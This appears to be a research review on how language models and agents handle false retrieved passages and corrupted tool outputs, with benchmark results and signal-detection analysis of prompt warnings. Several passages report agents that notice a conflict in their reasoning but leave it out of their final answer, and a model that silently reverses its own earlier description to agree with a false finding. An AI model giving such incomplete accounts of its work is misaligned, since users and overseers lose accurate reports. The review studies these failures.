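### Answering only from the context

The easiest way to ground a model is to tell it to use only the supplied text. Fasolino measured the effect of this instruction in a small system that runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The generator was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the evidence came mostly from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, plus ten passages he wrote himself. The system retrieved three passages for each question. Fasolino instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information".

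With clean passages, the model answered correctly 77.6% of the time and declined to answer 12.2% of the time. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly 83.7% of the time, so retrieval made it slightly less accurate. The losses came from questions where the retriever failed to find the answer. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but with the retrieved passages it replied that it lacked the information.

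In another condition, the model received three true passages on unrelated subjects. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Fasolino concludes that under this instruction the context replaces the model's knowledge rather than competing with it.

He then altered the passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". Some passages contained nothing that the rules could change, so he counted the edits that actually took effect:

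| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers with the altered detail | Answers that decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only the runs in which the model was right with clean passages. Fasolino calls this the fooled rate, but the name overstates how often the model believed something false, because the rate also counts runs in which the model declined to answer. With three altered passages, the model declined far more often than it repeated an altered detail. But declining didn't always mean that it had rejected the error. In 57.6% of the answers that contained an altered detail, the model also declined to commit, for example by quoting the false value and then saying that the context was insufficient.

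The rows are not fully comparable because they contain different mixes of questions. The runs with no successful edit had a refusal rate of 31.3%, compared with 12.2% for clean passages overall, so the questions in that row were probably harder for the system to begin with. The study is also small, with 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, and the 72.0% figure has an uncertainty range of 51.5% to 92.0%. An earlier version had no true baseline because a programming error altered at least one passage even when the setting was zero. Fasolino reran the experiment and withdrew several of his earlier claims.

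It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to the instruction. The test without passages used a different instruction, and no condition combined unrelated passages with permission to use memory. Larger models don't always obey such an instruction. Ming and colleagues told models to use "only the information provided in the context", but when the context contradicted basic science, GPT-4o gave the context's answer in 47.5% of cases. Fasolino's unrelated passages were an easier test, since his model only had to detect that the answer was missing.

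### The same answer, right and wrong

That 47.5% comes from the science questions in FaithEval, where the passages support false answers. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage explains that wood is magnetic and supports this with centuries of supposed observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. The true answer is that wood is buoyant. FaithEval counts "magnetic" as correct. The situated faithfulness score of Huang and colleagues, which measures robustness to false texts, gives credit only for the true answer:

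| The model's answer | Under FaithEval | Under a robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| **"Wood is magnetic"** | Correct | Wrong |
| **"Wood is buoyant"** | Wrong | Correct |

No answer to this question can be correct under both standards, so a model's two scores on a set of such questions can't add up to more than 100%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When given one, it ignored the passage about half the time, which is a failure by FaithEval's standard, and it gave up many answers it knew, which is a failure by the other.

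The choice of standard also affects which model looks best. Phi-3-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, came first of 18 models on the false passages, while GPT-4o came seventeenth. Mistral 7B came last without passages and third with false ones. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.44, so the models that knew more science tended to score worse on the false passages, though with 18 models this could partly be chance. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked near the top on both.

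Other evaluations have adopted FaithEval's standard. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and counts following a false passage as a success. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) includes a prompt for an automatic grader, which is given the question, context and answer and must fail any answer that contradicts the context or adds outside information. A model that corrected the passage about wood would fail on both grounds, and a developer who used this grader as a reward would train the model to leave the error uncorrected. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, raise the same problem for medicine, where faithfulness to the context is generally desirable but the context may conflict with safety protocols.

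In FaithEval's defense, a model could get full marks on both tests by answering "magnetic" when told to use only the passage and "buoyant" otherwise. But Ming and colleagues motivate the benchmark with web retrieval, where sources vary in credibility, and someone who searches the web for why wood floats usually wants the real reason.

Ming and colleagues chose science questions because their answers don't depend on context. Unlike the location of a capital city, the fact that wood isn't magnetic won't change after a model's training ends, so the argument that an altered passage represents updated information doesn't work well here either.

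FaithEval does reward some forms of doubt. In one part, the passage lacks the answer and the model should say "unknown". In another, two documents disagree and the model should say "conflict", which GPT-4o did in 93.2% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 94.4%. The instruction to look for conflicts lowered accuracy on normal passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. FaithEval does not count a disagreement between a document and the model's own knowledge as a conflict.

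These results also suggest that training for grounding has not made models uniformly deferential. Bang and colleagues point out that model development prioritizes factual accuracy, and that models often return to common knowledge when a passage contradicts it. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that methods for improving factual accuracy can make models less faithful to the context. So developers are pushing models both to follow the context and to rely on what they already know, and the outcome depends on the balance. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested still deferred to the corrupted result in most searches that contained one.

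### Modelling the conflict

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues argue that existing grounding methods make a model faithful by suppressing its stored knowledge, which weakens its ability to evaluate a passage. On average, the existing methods they tested reduced over-confidence errors, in which the model relies on its memory and ignores the passage, by 6.65 percentage points. But the methods also increased incorrect-match errors, in which the model abandons its memory but takes the wrong information from the passage, by 6.42 points, so there was almost no overall gain.

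FaithfulRAG, their own method, brings the conflict into the open in three steps:

1. The model writes down what it knows about the question. It lists the relevant concepts, turns them into a short text and extracts individual facts from it.
2. The system splits the retrieved context into chunks and selects those most similar in meaning to the model's facts. These are the places where memory and context are most likely to agree or clash.
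3. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether it is reliable and complete. If not, it adds more of the original context and reasons through the question again.

FaithfulRAG improved results with and without conflicts. When the passages contained swapped-in false names, it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD from 69.5% to 86.3%. With unaltered passages, it raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6% on SQuAD and from 84% to 85.3% on MuSiQue. Most of the competing methods lost accuracy on unaltered passages, and one prompting method fell to 81.4% on SQuAD. FaithfulRAG also reduced both kinds of mistake on average, although incorrect-match errors on MuSiQue rose from 5.2% to 6%.

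This is a good answer to the complaint that grounding makes models worse readers, but not to the complaint that it makes them believe false passages, because the 86.3% is a score for giving the false name. The method also has no step in which the model's own knowledge can override the retrieved context. That knowledge helps to select chunks, but the final answer always comes from the context, whether from the selected chunks or the whole.

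The paper shows the result in a worked example, where the model answers a FaithEval question about what happens when a meteorite impact makes a planet rotate faster. The planet's days get shorter, but according to the passage, its gravity gets stronger. The model writes down correct facts about angular momentum, finds the passage's claim, notes that there is "no conflicting information" and answers that gravity will become stronger, which FaithEval counts as correct.

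Zhang, Xiang and colleagues treat distrust as a defect. When they replaced their method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the average score over four datasets fell by 17.1 points, which they attribute to the model growing distrustful of conflicting contexts. On SQuAD and MuSiQue the conflicting contexts were false, so distrust was the right response if the user wanted the truth. Their explanation is also uncertain, because ordinary reasoning scored only about two points lower than the plain model with the full context.

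Newer methods such as intent-guided decoding and TRACE aim for both faithfulness and robustness, but FaithfulRAG can still be a good choice when the source is reliable. In the worst case on SQuAD, where every additional false name replaced a true answer, FaithfulRAG would lose 16.8 points on false passages and gain 1.4 on true ones. If those figures held in use, it would still improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 8% of the passages were false.

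## How often models accept wrong outputs and dismiss correct ones

If training teaches agents to defer to tools, we would expect them to accept wrong outputs often and reject correct ones seldom. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools, without warning the models that a tool might be wrong.

### Three corrupted tools

The search tests used 418 factual questions. The false answers included plausible ones, such as the name of a former chancellor, irrelevant ones, such as "11", and invented ones, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

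The researchers replaced one main claim in each document summary written by the sub-agent model. For example, the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, described a design based on convolution instead of attention. In the code interpreter's output, they multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

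With plausible errors of these kinds, the results were:

| Tool | Average adoption rate | Lowest and highest model | Average override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search engine** | 68.0% | 41.1% and 83.4% | 56.4% |
| **Sub-agent** | 40.1% | 22.5% and 61.4% | 26.8% |
| **Code interpreter** | 35.5% | 4.9% and 60.4% | 33.5% |

No model consistently resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong numbers but 67.7% of the false search answers. Four larger commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did somewhat better than average on search, but still adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers on a subset of 90 questions. They also gave up 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without a tool.

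Agents were better at resisting errors that looked odd. They adopted irrelevant search answers 12.6% of the time and invented ones 36.9% of the time, perhaps because an invented name at least fits a question about who was chancellor. With the code interpreter, they adopted 35.5% of wrong numbers on average, but the rate was 56.3% when the number had the right sign and 14.7% when it had the wrong sign.

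How often agents adopted wrong outputs also depended on the type of calculation. When the wrong result had the right sign, agents adopted 20.5% of sums and 64.4% of products. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 98.7% of the wrong logarithms, and the rate was the same for those it could work out without the tool.

The 68.0% figure comes from tests in which the tools were consistently wrong. The rewriting removed the correct answer from the search results, so an agent that searched again found more support for the false one. The code interpreter applied the same factor on every call, so running a program twice gave the same wrong number. One bad page among several good ones might mislead agents less.

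Adoption rose to 94.7% when agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the override rate was 91.9%. But the agents had good reason to follow the report. They had not seen the documents, and they answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly without a report, compared with 99.2% with a correct one. Some of the "known" answers they gave up were also probably lucky guesses, because each question had four options and an agent guessing at random would be right in at least two of three attempts on about 16% of questions.

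Models did worse when two tools gave wrong outputs. Six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of these problems when the outputs were correct, but only 20% to 26% when both tools were wrong. The override rate was about 50% or higher for each tool.

In these experiments, six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly when given correct search results, so false alarms can have caused at most 5.8% of their answers to be wrong. With a working code interpreter, they were right 99.8% of the time. There may still have been false alarms in which an agent doubted a correct number and then reached the same number by itself, but these would only have taken extra time.

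### The same error from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also put the corrupted content directly into the prompt, as information from the user. Six models adopted the code interpreter's wrong numbers in 40.2% of cases when they came from the tool, but in 1.8% when they came from the user. The source made little difference for search results (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user) or summaries (39.0% and 36.7%).

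These results don't show that agents generally trust tools more than users. The gap for numbers may come from the setup, because the prompt told agents to use the code interpreter when they had one. When the user supplied the number, the agent had no interpreter and may have done the arithmetic itself.

When numbers came from the user, adoption of wrong numbers was 38.4 points lower, but accuracy with correct numbers was also 3.2 points lower. Even if every avoided adoption became a right answer, presenting numbers as user text would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of them were wrong.

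In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) found a modest difference in the other direction. They tested whether agents would call an unsuitable function after reading a misleading recommendation. Eleven models did so in 36.3% of cases when a confident user made the recommendation and in 27.8% when it appeared in a tool output. Following a recommendation is closer to obeying than to believing, but the result is another reason to doubt that agents give tools special authority.

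### Conflicts that agents leave out of their answers

Agents often behaved as if they had detected a problem. Nearly every model called the code interpreter more often when the interpreter's outputs were wrong. The two Qwen models described earlier usually mentioned a conflict and wrote down the correct value in their reasoning, even in runs where they then gave the wrong value.

GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano seem to have rarely done the calculation themselves, so they had nothing to compare with the tool's number, whereas the Qwen models had both numbers and chose the wrong one. When the GPT models adopted a wrong number, a conflict appeared in the summaries of their reasoning in 4.1% of cases for mini and 13.8% for nano, and the correct value appeared in less than 1% for both. OpenAI provides only these summaries, so the full reasoning may contain more.

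Across search and code, models warned the user about the error in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained one. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search answers where it adopted false content. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan looked at what agents wrote immediately after a faulty output. The agents worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. Each trial with a fault had only one, and the tools worked normally afterward. A silent fault changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. An explicit fault returned an error message for a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. A language model that was not told whether the trial contained a fault then judged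 whether the agent had treated the output as a problem.

The agents noticed each of the three explicit faults in 91% to 92% of trials, even though the faults call for different responses. The corresponding figures given earlier were 58.8% for silent faults and 26.8% for trials without a fault. If the 26.8% is the false-alarm rate, the agents' sensitivity to silent errors is

d′ = z(0.588) − z(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84.

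For explicit errors, d′ is about 2.0. A d′ of 0.84 is better than chance but too low for reliable error detection. If 1% of outputs were wrong, only about 2% of the outputs flagged at that d′ would be wrong.

But 26.8% is probably too high as a false-alarm rate, because an agent can report a problem without doubting the output that revealed it. If a directory listing correctly shows that a file is missing, an agent that points this out has not raised a false alarm. The judge also made mistakes, and agreed with a human coder on only 85.9% of 92 trials. Kraishan excluded trials in which the judged call returned a genuine error, so those don't inflate the figure.

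Agents would make the same kinds of remarks in the trials with faults, so a correction has to lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If unrelated remarks occur in 19% of all trials, the false-alarm rate is about 10%, agents actually noticed about 49% of silent errors, and d′ is about 1.3. Some agents may also have noticed an error but written nothing, which the method counts as a miss.

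Models can notice a fault without mentioning it, which may explain why two studies disagree about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models reported faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points overall and by 16.6 points for Qwen3, where the difference was largest. But in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models adopted fewer plausible errors from every tool. The reasoning version of the larger model adopted 19.2% of wrong numbers, compared with 37.9% for the ordinary version. Both results could hold if reasoning models mention suspicious outputs less often but change what they do in response more often. In Kraishan's comparison, the reasoning models changed their next action after a fault more often than the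 ordinary models, by 10.4 points.

Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated environment. Runs with a silent fault ended in the same state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. The comparison covers changes to things such as files and bookings, so an agent could leave all of those in order and still report a wrong figure to the user.

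### Deference to specialist tools

Some tools are trained models and can be wrong much of the time. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subject categories. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items, here citations between papers. The agents used Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and were prompted to consult their tools before answering.

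The 7-billion-parameter agent gave the network's answer for between 97.6% and 99.2% of papers, depending on how often neighboring papers shared a category. It could also request a score that flags likely mistakes, but in 83% of cases it made one call, read the category and stopped. Smaller agents deferred less, with average agreement with the network of about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 98% at 7 billion.

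Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference, and the agent showed little sign of judging individual outputs. But following the network was the right choice by the rule r > q. The network's accuracy was 30%, 44% and 71% on three groups of papers, compared with 16%, 20% and 42% for the 7-billion-parameter agent without a tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent, which deferred less, was 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the network.

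Wang and Vemuri estimate that, by deferring to the network, the largest agent scored 12 to 22 percentage points below an ideal chooser that always knows which of three methods will be right. One of those methods, looking up the categories of neighboring papers, came from a separate condition in which the agent had a different tool. The researchers estimate that a practical rule using standard signs of uncertainty would recover only a sixth to a third of that gap, so more suspicion would have helped this agent little without better evidence of when the network fails.

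In medical imaging, agents sometimes abandoned answers that were better than the tool's. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four Claude models yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence that named a radiologist as the source, and answered again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct first answer:

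| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned after the tool's finding | Abandoned after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The samples are tiny, and the 7.7% for Opus 5 reflects a single answer. Sonnet 5 also looks more resistant than it was, because in 7 of its 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding. In the other 8, it abandoned its answer 3 times (37.5%).

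Opus 5 resisted the tool's false findings largely by ignoring the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool offered the true finding or the false one. It got 12 of the 18 right when the findings were false, so it got at most 14 right when they were true, which leaves at least four wrong answers when the tool had given the right one. Opus 5 rejected the tool's findings more readily than Haiku 4.5 did, but these results are little evidence that it was good at telling true findings from false ones.

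Agents adopted wrong numbers more often from the code interpreter than from the user, but the results for the radiologist were the reverse. Roy and colleagues can't say whether the models deferred to the radiologist or to text directly in the conversation, because both changed together. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as having its normal curve, then agreed with the radiologist's false claim and reported that the curve was gone. It cited the image in its second explanation without indicating that it had described the same image differently before.

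### Keeping a belief against correct evidence

Other agents ignore correct evidence, as the mathematics models described earlier did with correct results from their own code. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had seven models answer questions once from memory and once using only tools. When a model's two answers differed, it had to choose between them.

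GPT-4o relied on its memory in 41.9% of cases where only the tool was right, and on the tool in 41.7% of cases where only its memory was right. This gives a d′ (a measure of how well it distinguished correct tool outputs from wrong ones) of only about 0.4, with no overall bias toward either source. The figures are rough because the paper defines the two rates inconsistently.

Three smaller models almost never chose the tool wrongly, because they hardly relied on tools at all. This was reasonable for one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered about 49% of the questions correctly from memory and only 12% with tools. The value of r therefore depends on both the tool and how well the agent uses it.

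Scientific work gives agents more opportunities to neglect evidence, because the results usually need interpretation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested agents on chemistry problems with simulated experiments and some real laboratory equipment. The researchers annotated the agents' steps in 619 tasks. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time.

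One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, but then guessed without consulting the list. Another mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation, blamed the resulting problem on the heating rate, and kept all six of its hypotheses even after three errors.

The 68% figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because a long task gives an agent many chances to overlook something, and an agent that never looks at a list has not judged it to be wrong. The study also covered only three underlying models, and according to Science News, reasoning models have not been tested on these tasks.

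*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a more controlled test that gave agents biological data intact, with the evidence for the correct answer removed, or with that evidence reversed. Harmless edits, such as renaming identifiers, changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents registered the loss but still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often did not change the answer.

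Agents that kept their original answer after someone edited the data may still have been right about the world if they remembered the answer from published research. In that case, they were unfaithful to the data in the same way that a model is unfaithful to a passage when it says that wood floats and the passage falsely says it doesn't. But a scientist who asks an agent to analyze new measurements needs to know whether the answer comes from those measurements or from memory.

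### What could produce both patterns

Agents could both accept too much and neglect too much if they are generally poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and their circumstances decide which way they lean. The experiments by Kraishan, by Yang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues allow a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
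|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent faults in multi-step tasks** | 58.8% | 26.8% | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| **Plausible false search results, six models** | 24.6% | about 5.8% | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| **GPT-4o choosing between tool and memory** | 58.3% | 41.9% | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The first row is based on written reactions and the other two on answers, so small differences between the rows mean little. The search figures count every wrong answer after a correct result as a rejection, and every answer without the false content as a successful rejection. Still, sensitivity is below 1 in all three rows, while the criterion ranges from neutral to strongly biased toward acceptance.

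The form of the evidence may partly explain why some agents adopted false search results while the chemistry agents neglected their measurements. In both situations, the agent ends up with the answer that takes the least work. A search result, a summary or a calculator's number often contains an answer that the agent can copy. The agent has to interpret a chemical spectrum, and if it fails, it still has the answer it started with.

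It doesn't explain why Opus 5 ignored a tool that stated its finding explicitly. Opus 5 had already committed to an answer, which might have made it less likely to change that answer. But Haiku 4.5 had also committed to an answer and usually gave it up, so commitment can't be the whole explanation either.

A direct test would give the same agents the same questions with both correct and incorrect evidence. Half of the evidence would be stated conclusions and half would be raw data. In some trials, the agents would commit to an answer before seeing the evidence. If the form of the evidence determines whether agents accept it, the same agent should adopt false conclusions and neglect correct data, whether or not it answered first. If prior commitment determines this instead, agents that answered first should reject more evidence of both forms, including correct evidence.

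## What warnings about unreliable tools do

The easiest way to make an agent less trusting of its tools is to add a one-sentence warning to the prompt, which requires no retraining. The agent may then reject more wrong outputs, but it may also reject more correct ones, so anyone testing a warning has to count both.

### The broken calculator with a warning

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tried three kinds of warning on models with a broken calculator. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and damaged each result by changing a digit, by adding or removing digits, or by flipping the sign, so that 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 got 22.7% of the answers right, compared with 85.3% at its best without a calculator. (That drop of 62.6 points is larger than the 47% that the paper's main text gives as the maximum.)

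The simplest warning was a disclaimer, "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers", followed by a request to verify the output. A longer version added a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the researchers computed from how many characters differed between the calculator's result and the true one. The third warning was a checklist for verifying the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the digits, which matched the kinds of errors the researchers had introduced.

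They also ran the accept-or-reject test described earlier, with 300 wrong results and 300 correct ones. The disclaimer had these effects when models weren't told to reason step by step:

| Model | Right answers, no warning | Right answers, disclaimer | Right verdicts, no warning | Right verdicts, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 23% | 53% | 79% | 86% |
| **Command-R** | 16% | 14% | 62% | 64% |
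| **Command-R+** | 57% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| **GPT-4** | 76% | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| **Gemini 1.5** | 84% | 90% | 92% | 94% |

Nine of the ten scores rose with a warning. But the answers come from tests in which the calculator was always broken, so a model could not lose points by distrusting it. The verdicts are better evidence because half of them concern correct results. Without a warning, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, mostly erred by accepting wrong results. With one, they leaned heavily toward rejecting results, including many correct ones. The larger models made both errors at similar rates.

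Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made verdicts less accurate. With the disclaimer, for example, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 67%. Most errors with step-by-step reasoning were false alarms, which Sun and colleagues traced to the model miscopying part of the equation as it redid the calculation, then rejecting the calculator's correct result. Asking a model to verify an output can therefore reduce accuracy if the model calculates less reliably than the tool.

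### Why a half-wrong test flatters suspicion

Accuracy could rise despite the false alarms because half of the results were wrong. The paper doesn't break down each model's errors by type, so the split below is invented, but it adds up to GPT-3.5's totals of about 126 mistakes in 600 without a warning and 84 with the disclaimer:

| | Wrong results accepted, out of 300 | Correct results rejected, out of 300 | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if 1% are wrong |
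|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 120 | 6 | 79% | 98% |
| **Disclaimer** | 17 | 67 | 86% | 78% |

Sensitivity is the same in both rows, with a d′ of about 2.3, so the model is no better at telling wrong results from correct ones. Its accuracy on the balanced test rises by seven points only because its criterion has moved from +0.9 to −0.4. With a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time, the same shift would lower accuracy by 20 points.

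When half the outputs are wrong and both errors count equally, the best criterion is zero. A trusting model starts well above zero, so almost any warning that makes it more suspicious will improve its score, unless the criterion ends up far below zero. In the example, the disclaimer makes the model catch 103 more wrong results and reject 61 more correct ones. The disclaimer therefore improves accuracy only if more than 61/(61 + 103), or 37%, of the results are wrong.

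The disclaimer may have improved GPT-4's sensitivity. Its verdicts went from 92% to 95% correct, and if its errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms both times, its d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.3. But the difference is only about 18 verdicts out of 600, so part of it could be chance.

The confidence score should have helped much more than it did. It was based on the true answer, so a correct result presumably got a perfect score and a damaged one got less. A model could then have judged every result correctly by rejecting anything below a perfect score. But with the score in the prompt and no step-by-step reasoning, the five models' verdicts were right 67% to 94% of the time, about the same as with the disclaimer alone. They seem to have treated the score as another warning instead of using it to identify the wrong results.

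The models' rejection rates also followed the number of changed characters in a wrong answer more closely than the size of the numerical error. When the true product was above a million, the rejection rate fell sharply for every model, and a warning to be careful doesn't make products that large easier to check.

The disclaimer did less for tools that made natural mistakes. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the outputs of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner, and scored the models from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. For the object detector, the disclaimer left GPT-4o at 68 and Gemini at 60. For the planner, it moved GPT-4o from 43 to 42 and Gemini from 49 to 55. A checklist of common planner failures, such as reaching for an object that is too far away, raised Gemini's score to 63. The gain looks like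 better sensitivity, since the checklist describes what a bad plan looks like. With the object detector, both models rejected many results that were good enough for the task, and they did very badly on images where the detector had made no mistakes.

### Three instructions and their price

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models, measuring how accurate the agents were when tool outputs were correct and how often they adopted corrupted ones. COMPARE tells the agent to compare the tool's output with its own prior knowledge and the task's constraints, and to base its answer on that comparison. VERIFY applies only when the agent sees a conflict, and in search it requires one substantially different query that looks for independent evidence against the result. DISCLOSE tells the agent to state the competing claims in its answer and explain which one it uses and why.

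Each cell gives accuracy with correct outputs, then the adoption rate with corrupted ones:

| Tool | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search engine** | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| **Sub-agent** | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| **Code interpreter** | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

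In search, COMPARE lowers adoption the most, by 7.8 points, but it also costs 3.3 points of accuracy when the results are correct. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often results are wrong. Let w be the share of corrupted outputs, g the drop in adoption and k the accuracy lost with correct outputs. If every avoided adoption becomes a correct answer, the instruction raises overall accuracy when

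w × g > (1 − w) × k, or w > k / (k + g).

For COMPARE in search, this gives 3.3/(3.3 + 7.8), or about 30%. A search engine that returned false answers that often would be very poor.

The 7.8-point drop also overstates COMPARE's effect. The adoption rate counts only runs in which the agent received the false answer, and the instruction changed which questions those were. For example, GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but the second figure includes 85 questions that the first doesn't, and the model adopted the false answer on only 13 of them. On the 316 questions included in both figures, its rate fell by 3.1 points, from 70.2% to 67.1%. When Yang and colleagues matched questions this way for all six models, the average drop was 5.3 points, which moves the break-even fault rate to about 38%.

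Even 38% is a favorable estimate of COMPARE's break-even rate, because an agent that rejects a false answer can still give a different wrong one. These six models answered 52.7% of the search questions correctly without a tool. If they were right equally often after rejecting a false result, the 5.3-point drop in adoption would raise accuracy by 2.8 points, and the break-even rate would be about 54%.

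VERIFY offers a better trade-off. On matched questions in search, it lowered adoption by 4.0 points, and accuracy with correct results changed by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those figures give a break-even rate of about 2%. The data are compatible with an accuracy loss of 0.9 points, which would raise the rate to near 18%, still well below the rate for COMPARE. The main drawback is the extra search.

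The experiment may understate the value of VERIFY, because the researchers also corrupted the results of the follow-up query. If only one page were wrong, a second query could find the correct information.

In search, DISCLOSE lowered adoption by 2.9 points and accuracy by 0.9 points on matched questions. Adoption is a slightly odd measure of this instruction, since an answer that presents both the true and the false value without choosing doesn't count as adoption. Some of the 2.9-point drop may come from such answers, which are more honest but leave the user to decide which value is right.

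### Criterion or sensitivity in search

The matched figures allow the same rough calculation as in the previous section:

| Instruction | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 24.6% | 5.8% | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| **COMPARE** | 29.9% | 9.1% | 0.8 | +0.9 |
| **VERIFY** | 28.6% | 5.9% | 1.0 | +1.1 |
| **DISCLOSE** | 27.5% | 6.7% | 0.9 | +1.0 |

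On average, COMPARE made agents more suspicious of tool results (a shift in criterion) but no better at telling false results from correct ones (sensitivity). VERIFY may have raised sensitivity a little, and DISCLOSE hardly changed either measure. All of these changes were small, and agents still accepted about 70% or more of the false results under every instruction.

One model, Qwen3-30B, accounts for nearly all of the average loss in accuracy for COMPARE. With correct search results, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the accuracy of each of the other five models changed by less than one percentage point.

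Qwen3-30B may have searched less often with COMPARE. In the tests with corrupted results, it received the false answer on 90% of questions with the plain prompt but only 49% with COMPARE. If it skipped the search equally often when the results were correct, and answered those questions from memory, where it is right 42.3% of the time, its overall accuracy would be about 68%, close to the measured 71.5%. If so, the instruction made the model use the tool less rather than doubt particular results.

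Break-even rates for separate models are more useful than the average. For Qwen3-30B, COMPARE is worth using only if at least about 70% of results are corrupted. For the other five models together, it lowered adoption by 4.7 points and accuracy by 0.1 points. That gives a break-even rate of about 2% and suggests a small gain in sensitivity. A developer who read only the averages would reject COMPARE for models that it might help, or use it with one that it harms.

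In search, COMPARE reduced adoption by only 0.4 points each for two of those five models, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 nano. The largest drop under COMPARE was 11.9 points, for GPT-OSS-20B. Adoption by that model also fell by 11.3 points under VERIFY and 14.1 under DISCLOSE, so for this model, the exact instruction seems to matter less than the presence of one.

### Where the agent has something to compare

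Instructions to compare or verify should work best when the agent has good evidence of its own. In search, COMPARE lowered adoption from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, and from 80.3% to 76.0% for facts that change fast. Accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points for the unchanging facts and 3.6 for the fast-changing ones. These figures aren't matched by question, so the true drops in adoption are probably smaller. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent with outdated memory has little evidence against a false result and may doubt a correct one for a bad reason.

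The document summaries show the same pattern. COMPARE cut adoption from 33.0% to 11.4% for nineteenth-century novels such as *Moby-Dick*, whose summaries an agent can check against its memory. It cut adoption only from 58.2% to 54.1% for papers that appeared after the models' training, which an agent can't check this way.

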